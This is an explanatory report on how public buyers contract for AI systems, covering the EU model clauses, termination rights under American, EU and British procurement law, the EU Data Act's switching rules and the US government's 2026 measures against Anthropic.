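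Until then, a public buyer that wants high-risk safeguards for a marking tool has to write them into the contract. The EU has published model clauses for this purpose.

### What do the EU's model clauses require?

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025 to match the final AI Act. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the two templates, one for high-risk systems and one for others. Neither template binds anyone until a buyer puts it in a contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carry a disclaimer that they are a working document and not an official position.

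The "Risk management system" clause requires the supplier to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The supplier must then reduce them, test the system before delivery and continue this process throughout the contract. The ministry can insist on a test in its own schools, but the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A ministry that wants a say in that judgment, for example on how often the chatbot may give a 13-year-old dangerous advice, has to add a term to the contract.

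The supplier must deliver clear instructions for use and technical documentation that lets the ministry or an outside expert check compliance, and must update both at least whenever it substantially modifies the system. The system must also record events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hands them over without delay. An optional term gives the ministry real-time access. Logs containing pupils' conversations with a school chatbot are personal data, and keeping four years of them could breach the GDPR's limits on storage. The ministry should define which technical events the supplier must record and set a shorter retention period for the conversations.

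Under the heading "Human oversight", the clauses require that the people in charge be able to disregard or reverse an answer, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. The clauses qualify these measures as "appropriate and proportionate", so it is worth specifying what a stop means. For example, a ministry might want to switch off marking in one school while homework help continues everywhere else.

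If the supplier has reason to think that the system no longer meets the clauses, it must immediately correct the system and inform the buyer, even if no one has complained. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier cannot charge extra for work under the clauses, so bidders have to include the cost in their price.

Under the data terms, the ministry keeps all rights in its own data, and the supplier may use that data only to perform the contract. On request, the supplier must destroy the data and provide evidence of this, or return the latest version in a common file format. The supplier must also hand over its own and other companies' data sets on request, unless an annex provides otherwise. Read literally, this covers the data used to develop the system. Large AI developers are unlikely to give a ministry their training data, so a realistic chatbot contract will use the annex to exclude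 it.

The clauses bind the supplier but don't include a general requirement to pass its obligations on to the companies behind it. According to a drafting note, the data governance terms assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets, but the software company in the example does not have the developer's data sets. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access it needs. Until then, the ministry should ask bidders to show such an agreement.

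The light version covers the same main subjects, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. Buyers can adapt it to their needs. The light version would suit the chatbot while it only explains homework. If the ministry expects to add marking within the four years, it should start with the high-risk version, because a company that has already won the contract has less reason to accept stricter terms.

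### Audit without a right to terminate

The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a failure. The buyer may also publish the conclusions.

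Suppose an audit in March finds that the logs do not show which version of the model marked an essay. The ministry writes a report and gives the supplier until 30 June to fix this. If the supplier misses the deadline, it is "in default by operation of law", meaning it is formally in breach without further warning.

The high-risk clauses contain no right to terminate, for cause or for convenience, and do not say what follows from a default. The main contract or national contract law has to determine the consequences. Under Dutch law, for instance, default can allow a party to claim damages and end the contract. A ministry in another country should not assume that "default" has the same effect there, and should state in the main contract that it may terminate if a repair deadline is missed.

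The duty to repair defects applies when the supplier breaches "the obligations under this article", meaning the article on compliance and audit. A supplier could argue that poor logging breaches a different article, so the duty does not apply. The purpose of an audit makes that argument weak, but replacing "this article" with "these clauses" would remove it.

The clauses deliberately leave out other subjects. The European Commission's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023), the earlier draft, left matters such as payment, delivery times, liability and the applicable law to the main contract. The current clauses are also a schedule to a larger agreement. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch points out that they do not cover duties under other laws such as the GDPR, so the ministry still needs its processor contract.

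### Are the clauses too empty to use?

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells thinks that the model clauses offer little more than a structured list of things to consider. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels, and the annex on robustness and cybersecurity is nearly as empty. Public buyers who hoped for a "plug and play" contract will be disappointed. He argues that the clauses need a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would take significant investment. His deeper objection is that, with little regulation of how public bodies acquire and use AI, procurement officials have become the gatekeepers, a role he believes they cannot perform effectively.

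Some practising lawyers are more positive. *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, by the law firm Cooley, calls the clauses a practical tool for private organisations too. Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as an increasingly reliable source of best practice. The best reply to Sanchez-Graells is that no central author could fill in the annexes, because a marking tool and a system for spotting leaks in water pipes need different measures of accuracy. The audit, the logs and the duty to correct faults also work without any figures.

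That reply answers only part of the criticism. If the accuracy annex is empty, the ministry can audit the chatbot but has no agreed level to hold it to. The ministry could set its own test, in which the chatbot marks 500 essays that two experienced teachers have already marked and must come within one grade of their mark in at least 95 percent of cases. It would repeat the test whenever the model changes. Choosing those figures takes expertise in teaching and statistics. A national ministry can probably find that expertise, but a town council buying for three schools may not, so a shared library would help the council most. Postponing the high-risk duties has strengthened the objection about gatekeepers, because buyers must now manage without those duties for another year.

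### How the Commission repaired its Microsoft contract

The European Commission has had to repair its own contract for Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. It uses the software under a licence agreement that covers several EU institutions. In May 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how those institutions handle personal data, opened an investigation into the Commission's use of the package. The investigation followed the Court of Justice's 2020 judgment on transfers of personal data to the United States (EDPS, *European Commission's use of M365 infringes data protection rules*, 2024). A contract for a chatbot raises the same questions.

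In March 2024, the EDPS decided that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken the EU institutions' data protection regulation, which has requirements closely resembling the GDPR's. The breaches concerned the purposes for which Microsoft used the data, transfers abroad and unauthorised disclosures, according to Crowell's *Cloud GDPR risks highlighted by European Commission ruling over Microsoft 365 use*. The EDPS ordered the Commission to suspend data flows to Microsoft companies and their subcontractors in countries without adequate protection, and to bring its use of the software into compliance. The deadline for both orders was 9 December 2024, according to ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use*.

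These orders bound the Commission as the customer. Microsoft was not their addressee, so the Commission had to obtain the changes by negotiation. It sent a compliance report three days before the deadline and further contract amendments in July 2025. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, describes what changed:

- **Purposes.** The Commission specified which types of data Microsoft may process and why. It gave binding written instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors, and took measures to keep the limits in place if Microsoft changes how the services work.
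- **Transfers.** The amended contract names the countries to which data may go. Microsoft also moved more of its staff and processing into the EU.
- **Disclosures.** For data processed in Europe, only EU or national law may prevent Microsoft from telling the Commission that someone has demanded it.

Wiewiórowski, who headed the EDPS, concluded that the Commission now controlled how it used the software, and he closed the case without anyone having terminated the contract. Correcting the problems had taken 16 months from the decision and four years from the start of the investigation.

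A school ministry could copy most of these terms, especially the one on later changes to the service, since chatbots change faster than word processors. The Commission's basis for occasional transfers to countries without adequate protection may be harder to reproduce. It relied on an exception for important reasons of public interest, after showing that such transfers were rare. The ministry could hardly use that exception if its chatbot sent every pupil's question to such a country. It would also have less bargaining power than a customer buying for several EU institutions.

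A contract cannot remove a supplier's duties under foreign law. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive testified under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data*. A ministry can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key. This is much harder with a school chatbot, because the model normally needs the unencrypted text of a pupil's question to answer it.

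## When may a public buyer end an AI contract, and what follows?

The European Commission fixed its Microsoft contract rather than ending it. A buyer that wants to end its contract needs a right to do so, and some legal systems grant that right more readily than others. American federal agencies can almost always end a contract without giving a reason. EU and British procurement law add a few narrow grounds for termination, mostly concerning a flawed award or the supplier's record, and leave ordinary breaches to the contract and national contract law.

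### The American clause

Most AI products that US agencies buy count as commercial, so the contract includes FAR clause 52.212-4, the standard terms for commercial products and services. The government rewrote this clause in November 2025 as part of a full FAR overhaul, and the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) reproduces the new text. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required its contracting officers to use the revised rules since 1 February 2026. The rewrite is not yet a permanent regulation. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all agencies have adopted the overhaul texts, but the council that maintains the FAR proposed this part only on 18 September 2026 and has set no date for a final rule.

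Under the convenience paragraph, an agency may end all or part of a contract "for its sole convenience". The supplier must then stop work immediately and make its subcontractors stop too. The agency pays a share of the price equal to the share of the work done before the notice. It also pays reasonable charges that result from the termination, if the supplier can prove them from its ordinary records. It does not pay for anything the supplier could reasonably have avoided.

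The paragraph on cause lets the agency end the contract if the supplier defaults, fails to comply with any of the contract's terms, or fails to give "adequate assurances of future performance" when asked. The agency must first send a cure notice, unless the problem is late delivery. The clause does not specify how long the supplier has to fix the problem. Other federal contracts usually allow at least ten days, but the procedures that set this minimum do not apply to commercial purchases. If the supplier fails to fix the problem, the contracting officer sends a written decision with reasons, which the supplier may appeal. The officer also reports the termination to a federal database that other agencies consult when choosing suppliers.

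An agency that ends a contract for cause pays nothing for services it has not accepted, and it can claim damages. If the termination for cause turns out to have been unjustified, it automatically becomes a termination for convenience.

The supplier has no matching right to end the contract. It must keep performing while a dispute is pending, so a developer that switched off its model in protest would risk a termination for cause. General contract law might excuse the developer if the government had seriously broken the contract first, for example by refusing to pay. The FAR lets the parties adapt the termination paragraphs to customary commercial practice, so a developer could ask for 60 days' notice or a fee for early cancellation.

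### What limits have the courts set?

American courts rarely stop a termination for convenience. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a company all the pest-control work at a housing project, then gave some of it to a cheaper provider whose price it had known before signing. The court did not let the Navy use the convenience clause to excuse this. A later court narrowed that ruling in *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996), and a supplier now generally has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Judges presume good faith, so a supplier needs strong evidence, such as messages showing that an official wanted to punish it. An agency could normally end an AI contract because a new model was available at half the price.

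Termination for cause gets much closer scrutiny because the government must prove that the default justified it. Proof of poor work may not be enough. In a roofing dispute described in Law360's *Board Says Army Didn't Show Contract Ax Was Justified*, the Army proved serious deficiencies in how the contractor administered the contract but still lost. In a case about staffing failures, however, an appeals court upheld the Navy's termination for default, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the contractor's challenge, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Review Of Navy Contract Termination Suit*.

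These cases can take decades. The Navy cancelled its A-12 attack aircraft for default in 1991, and the two manufacturers settled with the government in 2014. Few disputes last that long, but even a two-year dispute would outlast most versions of an AI model.

The government can also act outside the contract, for example by removing a supplier under supply-chain security law, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Law360 covered that case in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

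### A $12 million subscription

Suppose an agency buys a year's access to a model for $12 million, billed at $1 million a month, and ends the contract after five months. The agency has accepted and paid for four months but has not paid for the fifth. The supplier had reserved computing capacity for the whole year and pays $600,000 to cancel the reservation. It could have resold $200,000 worth of that capacity but did not try. Closing the accounts costs the supplier another $100,000.

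If the agency ends the contract for convenience, it owes five twelfths of the price, or $5 million. It also owes $500,000 for the cancellation fee and closing costs, which excludes $200,000 that the supplier could have avoided. The agency has already paid $4 million, so it still owes $1.5 million. The supplier gets no profit for the remaining seven months.

Now suppose the agency ends the contract for cause, because the supplier replaced the promised model at the start of the fifth month and ignored a cure notice. The agency rejects that month's service and pays nothing for it. It then buys a replacement for the remaining seven months at $1.2 million a month, and claims the extra $1.4 million from the first supplier.

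| Amount, in millions of dollars | Convenience | Cause, upheld | Cause, overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Month 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Charges from the termination | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damages from the supplier | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| **Net payment to the first supplier** | **5.5** | **2.6** | **5.5** |
| Replacement for months 6 to 12 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| **Agency's total cost for the year** | **13.9** | **11.0** | **13.9** |

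If an appeals board decides that the contract allowed the supplier to update the model, the termination becomes one for convenience, as the last column shows. If the agency had already collected its damages, it would have to return the $1.4 million and pay the outstanding $1.5 million, with interest from the date of the supplier's claim.

Apart from interest and legal fees, the agency is no worse off than if it had terminated for convenience from the start. It therefore risks little money by alleging a breach, while the supplier has a default on its record until it wins. That gives the supplier a good reason to settle, even if it has done nothing wrong.

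The $5 million in the example is based on work spread evenly over the year. If $2.4 million of the price was instead for connecting the model to the agency's systems, and the supplier finished that in the first month, it could claim the full $2.4 million plus five twelfths of the remaining $9.6 million, or $6.4 million before charges. An agency can avoid this dispute by pricing the set-up separately.

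### Other transaction agreements

None of these rules applies automatically to an other transaction agreement, such as the Pentagon's prototype deals with OpenAI and Google. A court may read the convenience clause into an ordinary procurement contract even if the agency left it out, as one did in *G. L. Christian v. United States* (1963) because federal regulations required the clause. Those regulations do not require it in an other transaction, so the agency has only the rights it negotiated.

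Those rights can be more equal. A model agreement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lets either side end the agreement after consulting the other, if it reasonably decides that the results will not justify the resources. A developer with that term could end the work without alleging any fault by the government. The parties also have to decide what happens if the government wrongly terminates for cause. Unless they copy the rule that converts such a termination into one for convenience, the government could face an ordinary claim for breach, possibly including lost profit.

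The advertised value of an agreement is a poor guide to the cost of ending it, because that value limits what the buyer can spend without obliging the buyer to spend that much.

### The EU's three grounds

Article 73 of Directive 2014/24, the EU's main procurement directive, requires member states to make sure that public buyers can end a contract in at least three situations:

- The parties have changed the contract so substantially that the buyer should have held a new competition.
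- When the supplier won the contract, it already had a conviction for an offence such as corruption or fraud that should have excluded it.
- The Court of Justice has found, in a case brought against the member state, that the award seriously infringed EU law.

An education ministry might meet the first ground if it bought a homework chatbot and then had the supplier extend it to hospitals. A new version of the same model would seldom qualify, because it does not normally change the character of the purchase. The second ground covers only the supplier's position at the time of award. If a court convicts the supplier of bribery a year later, the ministry needs another ground to end the contract.

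Article 73 allows buyers to end the contract, but lawyers disagree about when they must. The Court of Justice has found a duty to do so in at least one situation. The German city of Braunschweig had awarded a 30-year waste contract without the required competition, and in 2007 the Court held that Germany had broken EU law by leaving the contract in force after an earlier judgment against it.

Poor performance alone does not fall under any of the three grounds. National law determines what a buyer can do about it and what the buyer owes if it ends the contract. For example, a French public buyer may end a contract in the public interest even if the contract does not provide for it. Under France's standard terms for IT purchases, the supplier by default gets 5 percent of the price of the remaining work, plus necessary costs it has not recovered. If the figures in the American example were in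 euros, the buyer would pay €5 million for the work done, €350,000 for the seven months of cancelled work and €500,000 in costs, or €5.85 million in total.

The EU may soon make some terminations compulsory. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the procurement directives, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). A draft had been circulating since July. Bestek's *Inside the Leaked Act’s Performance Rules* (2026) explains that Article 102 of that draft would oblige a buyer to end a contract in two cases:

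- A court convicts the supplier of an offence that requires exclusion. The buyer may keep the contract if overriding public interests make it vital.
- The Court of Justice, a procurement review body or a national supervisory authority finds the award invalid because of a serious breach of EU law.

The second case matters more for AI because ministries have been accepting pilots and cheap introductory offers without a full competition. Under the draft, a losing competitor could get a successful chatbot switched off by proving that the award was seriously unlawful. As Bestek describes it, the exception for vital contracts applies only to the first case. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the regulation and can change all of this before adopting it.

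### Britain's implied right

The Welsh Government (2024) notes that the Procurement Act 2023 contains no definitive list of reasons for ending a contract, and that the contract usually sets them out. The Act does add one right to every public contract. Under the heading *Terminating public contracts*, section 78 lets the buyer leave in three situations:

- The buyer considers that it awarded or changed the contract in material breach of procurement law.
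- Since the award, the supplier has become "excluded" or "excludable", meaning that the buyer would have to, or could, keep it out of a new competition. This also applies if the buyer discovers an older reason for treating the supplier as excludable.
- A subcontractor is excluded or excludable, and the buyer did not know about the subcontractor or the problem when it awarded the contract.

The parties cannot restrict this right by contract. UK Government guidance describes it as wider than the earlier British rules, which followed Article 73. A British buyer need not wait for the Court of Justice or any other court to rule against the award, and it can act on events after signature. Freeths' *Procurement Act 2023* adds that buyers no longer seem to have a firm duty to write such a right into each contract.

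The ground on subcontractors could be important for AI. Suppose a department buys a chatbot from a reseller and later learns that the developer of the underlying model could be excluded from public contracts for serious professional misconduct. If the developer counts as a subcontractor, the department may be able to end the contract, but only if it asked about subcontractors during the competition.

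Before terminating under section 78, the buyer must tell the supplier which ground applies and why it has decided to end the contract, and give the supplier a reasonable opportunity to respond. If the problem is a subcontractor, the buyer must also give the supplier a chance to replace that subcontractor. A reseller that offers several developers' models could do this quickly, but one that has built its whole product on a single model might need months.

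A town council that wants to end a contract because it considers the developer a national security threat must normally notify a minister. If the council relies on the discretionary security ground, the minister must also agree that the threat exists and that the contract should end. Central departments do not need the minister's agreement.

A buyer that ends a public contract must publish a termination notice within 30 days. Since 2026, buyers have also had to publish information about certain breaches, including those that lead to partial termination, damages or a settlement, according to JD Supra's *UK Procurement law*. This publicity can hurt a developer more than the lost income, because a serious breach of one public contract can let buyers exclude the supplier from others.

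Section 78 leaves payment to the contract, and British law has no equivalent of the American rule that protects buyers who wrongly terminate for breach. Suppose a British department ends a one-year, £12 million subscription after five months by wrongly alleging a breach, and has no right to leave for convenience. It pays £5 million for the service it received and may also have to compensate the supplier for the other seven months. If ending early saves the supplier £4 million in running costs, that claim is worth £3 million, which brings the total to £8 million. A right to leave on notice, which British government contracts often include, would probably reduce the claim.

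### When is a change in the model a breach?

An AI model is harder for a government to check than a lorry, because the model can change overnight behind the same web page and the contract may not promise a particular one. The usual grounds for ending the contract therefore depend heavily on how it describes the product.

| Event | When is it the supplier's breach? | Likely ground for leaving |
|---|---|---|
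| Unannounced model change | If the contract fixes the version or requires notice | Cause, after a chance to restore the old version |
| Withdrawal of the version bought | If the supplier promised that version for the whole term | Cause, unless the supplier has a valid excuse |
| Failed safety test | If the contract sets a pass mark, or the model is unfit for its stated purpose | Cause, after a chance to fix it |
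| New law against the use | Rarely, unless the supplier promised to adapt and did not | A change-of-law clause or convenience |
| Regulator's order | If the supplier's own violation led to the order | Cause, under the compliance clause |

When the reason for ending the contract is not a breach, the buyer needs a right to terminate for convenience or on notice. The special grounds in Article 73 and section 78 rarely help because they concern the award and the supplier's record, not how well a model works.

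**Model changes.** In the American clause, the description of what the agency is buying takes precedence over the rest of the contract. An upgrade therefore fulfils a contract for "the developer's most capable model", but if the description specifies a model and a release date, switching to another model is a breach even if the new one is better. To notice a change, the buyer could ask the model the same 200 questions every week and investigate when the answers shift. It should also insist on logs that show which version produced each answer, because it would struggle to prove its case without them.

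**Withdrawals.** A reseller that can no longer supply a model will probably blame the developer for retiring it. The American clause excuses a supplier only if the cause of the failure was beyond its reasonable control and the supplier was not at fault. A reseller that promised 12 months of a model, knowing that the developer could withdraw it on two weeks' notice, would have trouble meeting those conditions. A government order that forced the withdrawal would be a much better excuse. Buyers can avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance that the supplier may substitute a model that passes the same tests as the original.

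Suppose an agency tests a health chatbot on 200 questions and gets dangerous advice in three answers. If the contract allows a failure rate of 1 percent, the 1.5 percent rate is a breach, although the supplier might reasonably object that 200 questions are too few to prove it. If the contract sets no limit, the agency can rely on the standard warranty that the product is fit for the purpose the contract describes. It can also ask the supplier for assurances that the problem will not recur. If the supplier ignores the request, the agency has a separate ground for termination, which may be easier to prove than the fault in the model.

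When a new law makes the service illegal, neither side has done anything wrong. The American clause lists acts of the government as a possible excuse for the supplier, so the agency would normally terminate for convenience. In Britain, a contract can end by frustration if a later event makes performance illegal or impossible, but courts apply the doctrine narrowly. They would be reluctant to apply it to rules with a published start date, such as the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the parties could have planned for them.

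Whether a regulator's order puts the supplier in breach depends partly on who receives it. If a market surveillance authority tells a provider to withdraw an unsafe marking tool, the provider has probably broken its promise to comply with the law. An order addressed to the customer, as in the Microsoft 365 case, does not by itself show that the supplier has breached the contract. The customer then has to negotiate or pay to leave, unless the contract lets it terminate when a regulator forbids it to use the service.

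### What should the exit terms cover?

When an agency terminates a contract for convenience under clause 52.212-4, the supplier must "immediately stop all work". The clause does not require the supplier to return data or help the agency move to another service. Read literally, it requires the supplier to close the service on the day of the notice, so an agency with years of work stored in a chatbot could lose access before exporting it.

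The agency can solve this by putting exit terms in an addendum, which takes precedence over the termination paragraph. It can also end only part of the contract at first, cancelling new work but keeping access open for another month. GSA's AI clause covers data export and deletion in the contracts that include it, but exit terms should also cover the model and the transition.

When a contract ends, the supplier should export the buyer's data and delete its own copies only after the buyer has checked that it can open the files in another system. If the contract requires deletion within 10 days of termination and the export fails, the supplier may delete the only usable copy. The terms should list everything the buyer wants back, including chat histories, uploaded documents and the written instructions that officials gave the model.

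Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the buyer's own examples, such as 20,000 letters that officials have corrected. Even if the contract gives the buyer ownership of the tuned model, the buyer may be unable to take it when the contract ends, because it contains or depends on the developer's original weights. Some methods store the changes in a small separate file, but that file is useless without the original model. If the original is an open-weight model, the supplier can hand over the complete tuned model. Otherwise the buyer should ask for the 20,000 examples and the training settings, so it can fine-tune a competitor's model, and require the supplier to delete the tuned version. Deletion is especially important if the letters contained personal details, since a model can sometimes reproduce its training data.

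A buyer that alleges a breach needs the logs as evidence and should copy them before sending a termination notice. In larger American contracts, the supplier must keep its records on terminated work for three years after the final settlement. But this duty covers only records kept in the ordinary course of business, so it does not protect prompts that the supplier routinely erases after 30 days.

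During the transition, the buyer needs the old model to keep running while it tests the new one. In the $12 million example, three more months at the contract price would cost $3 million. The buyer should fix that price in advance, because a supplier about to lose the contract has little reason to offer a discount. The buyer should also require the supplier to provide this help after a termination for cause, when the two sides may be on bad terms.

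### Switching under the EU Data Act

In the EU, some exit terms are compulsory. The Data Act, a regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to move to another provider or to their own servers. It protects public bodies as well as companies, and it applies to American providers that serve customers in the EU. The provider must write these limits into the contract:

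| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Customer's notice that it wants to switch | At most two months |
| Transition to the new service | At most 30 days after the notice period |
| Transition if 30 days is technically unfeasible | At most seven months; the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request |
| Extension at the customer's request | Once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate |
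| Time to retrieve data after the transition | At least 30 days |

Suppose a ministry gives notice on 1 March 2027. The notice period ends by 1 May and the transition by 31 May. The ministry can retrieve its data until at least 30 June, after which the provider must erase it. Throughout the transition, the provider must help with the move and keep the service running, whereas American rules require the provider to stop work.

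From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for transferring the data out. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban does not cover normal subscription fees or penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. If a ministry with the €12 million subscription gave notice after five months, it might pay for two months of notice and one of transition, for a total of €8 million plus any penalty. The ministry would still have something close to a right to leave for convenience, which Article 73 does not provide. A penalty equal to the whole remaining price would defeat that right and be hard to reconcile with the Act's ban on contractual obstacles to switching.

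The Data Act covers "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of scalable computing resources. It does not mention AI model services by name, but the definition includes software that runs in the cloud, so a hosted chatbot almost certainly qualifies. Paid access to a developer's model through a programming interface probably qualifies too, although the developer could argue that it sells answers, not computing resources. A model that a ministry downloads and runs on its own servers is not covered, because no one is providing the ministry with a cloud service.

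Two exceptions to the switching rules could affect AI projects. The rules do not apply to a test version that the provider supplies for a limited time, so a ministry may have no right to switch during a pilot. A service built mostly for one customer is exempt from some of the rules, including the ban on charges, but a standard chatbot with a ministry's logo and a few special instructions would not qualify. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules for customised services and small providers under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, so a buyer with an older contract should check the current text.

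Even where the Act applies, a ministry has a right to export only the data it put in and the data its use generated, which should include prompts, answers and chat histories. The right excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property rights or trade secrets, so the developer can keep its weights. A fine-tuned model does not fit neatly into either category, because the ministry's examples helped to create it but most of it is the developer's. The European Commission has published non-binding standard clauses for cloud contracts, listed on its *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* page. A ministry that wants the tuned model, or at least the means to rebuild it, has to negotiate for that before it signs.

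## What happened when the US government ended its dealings with Anthropic?

When talks over the permitted uses of Claude failed in late February 2026, the US government went much further than simply ending its dealings with Anthropic. It took three steps, each based on a different legal power. The government could have left by ordinary means, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin sets out most of the record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

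| Step | Legal power | What it required | Compared with termination for convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon agreement | The agreement's own terms and ordinary purchasing powers | The Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic | Much the same |
| Order to all agencies, 27 February | President Trump cited none | Every agency stops using Anthropic's technology, some within six months | Covers all contracts at once and rules out new ones |
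| Supply chain risk designation, 3 March | Two statutes, sections 3252 and 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors keep Claude out of Pentagon work | Bars future contracts and subcontracts, and labels the supplier a security risk |

### The Pentagon agreement

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was to run for two years. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever formally terminated it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of US civil rights cases, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March. But government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin said this was because of an injunction she had issued in the meantime.

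Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. If it had done only that, Anthropic would have lost at most the unspent part of the agreement's $200 million ceiling. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The order to every agency

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that were already using it. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

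Terminating a contract for convenience ends only that contract, and the supplier can bid for others immediately. Trump, however, wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. The government usually excludes a supplier from all federal work through debarment, which gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic received neither before the announcement.

### The supply chain designation

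A little over an hour later, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. But he did not withdraw the post, and several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

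The formal designation was narrower. Hegseth signed it on 3 March under two statutes that Congress had passed to protect government computer systems:

- **Section 3252** lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines the danger as an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.
- **Section 4713**, passed in 2018, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information technology. Its definition covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

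Both statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company that had received the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. They also had to write the ban into every current and future contract with a defence supplier. A contractor that had built Claude into a Pentagon product therefore had to replace Claude, although it had broken no rule and taken no part in the dispute.

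### Taking Claude out of government systems

Many civilian agencies cut off access to Anthropic's models within days. On the first day, GSA suspended them on USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any work that used the company's models.

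The health department announced that it would disable Claude before it knew what depended on the model or what could replace it. On 2 March, the department was still telling staff to find out.

Agencies had more trouble when they got Claude through another company. State Department officials were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts.

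Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. For example, a contractor might have used Claude to write part of a program that schedules truck repairs. The program would run without Claude, but the contractor could not tell whether the ban covered the code. A termination clause rarely raises this problem, because it ends a service and does not affect finished work.

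The Pentagon gave itself the most time to stop using Anthropic's models. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once a model is running on those systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. Upgrading requires installing a completely new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before approving it for operations. A competitor's model would presumably need similar tests, and its developer would need the right security clearances. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months.

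Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in court that this was contradictory, since the Pentagon wanted to keep using a product it was forbidding its contractors to use. Vincent reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about a month after its own deadline. This suggests replacing a model in classified systems takes half a year or more, even for a determined buyer with several other suppliers under contract.

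Some parts of the government soon resumed dealings with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and offered it to government partners for defending software. On 17 April, White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on it. Lin cites news reports from about that time that the budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so an agency under Hegseth was reportedly adopting Mythos about seven weeks after he had designated Anthropic a risk. By September, GSA had negotiated its new discount on Anthropic's models.

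### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Congress lets only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, review exclusions under section 4713, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section there. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity in Lin's court in San Francisco.

Anthropic made similar arguments in both. It claimed that the government had punished it for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing, in breach of the Fifth. It also argued that Hegseth had misused the statutes and had no evidence that the company was a risk.

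The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was not protected speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet. It asked the judges to defer to the Pentagon on national security.

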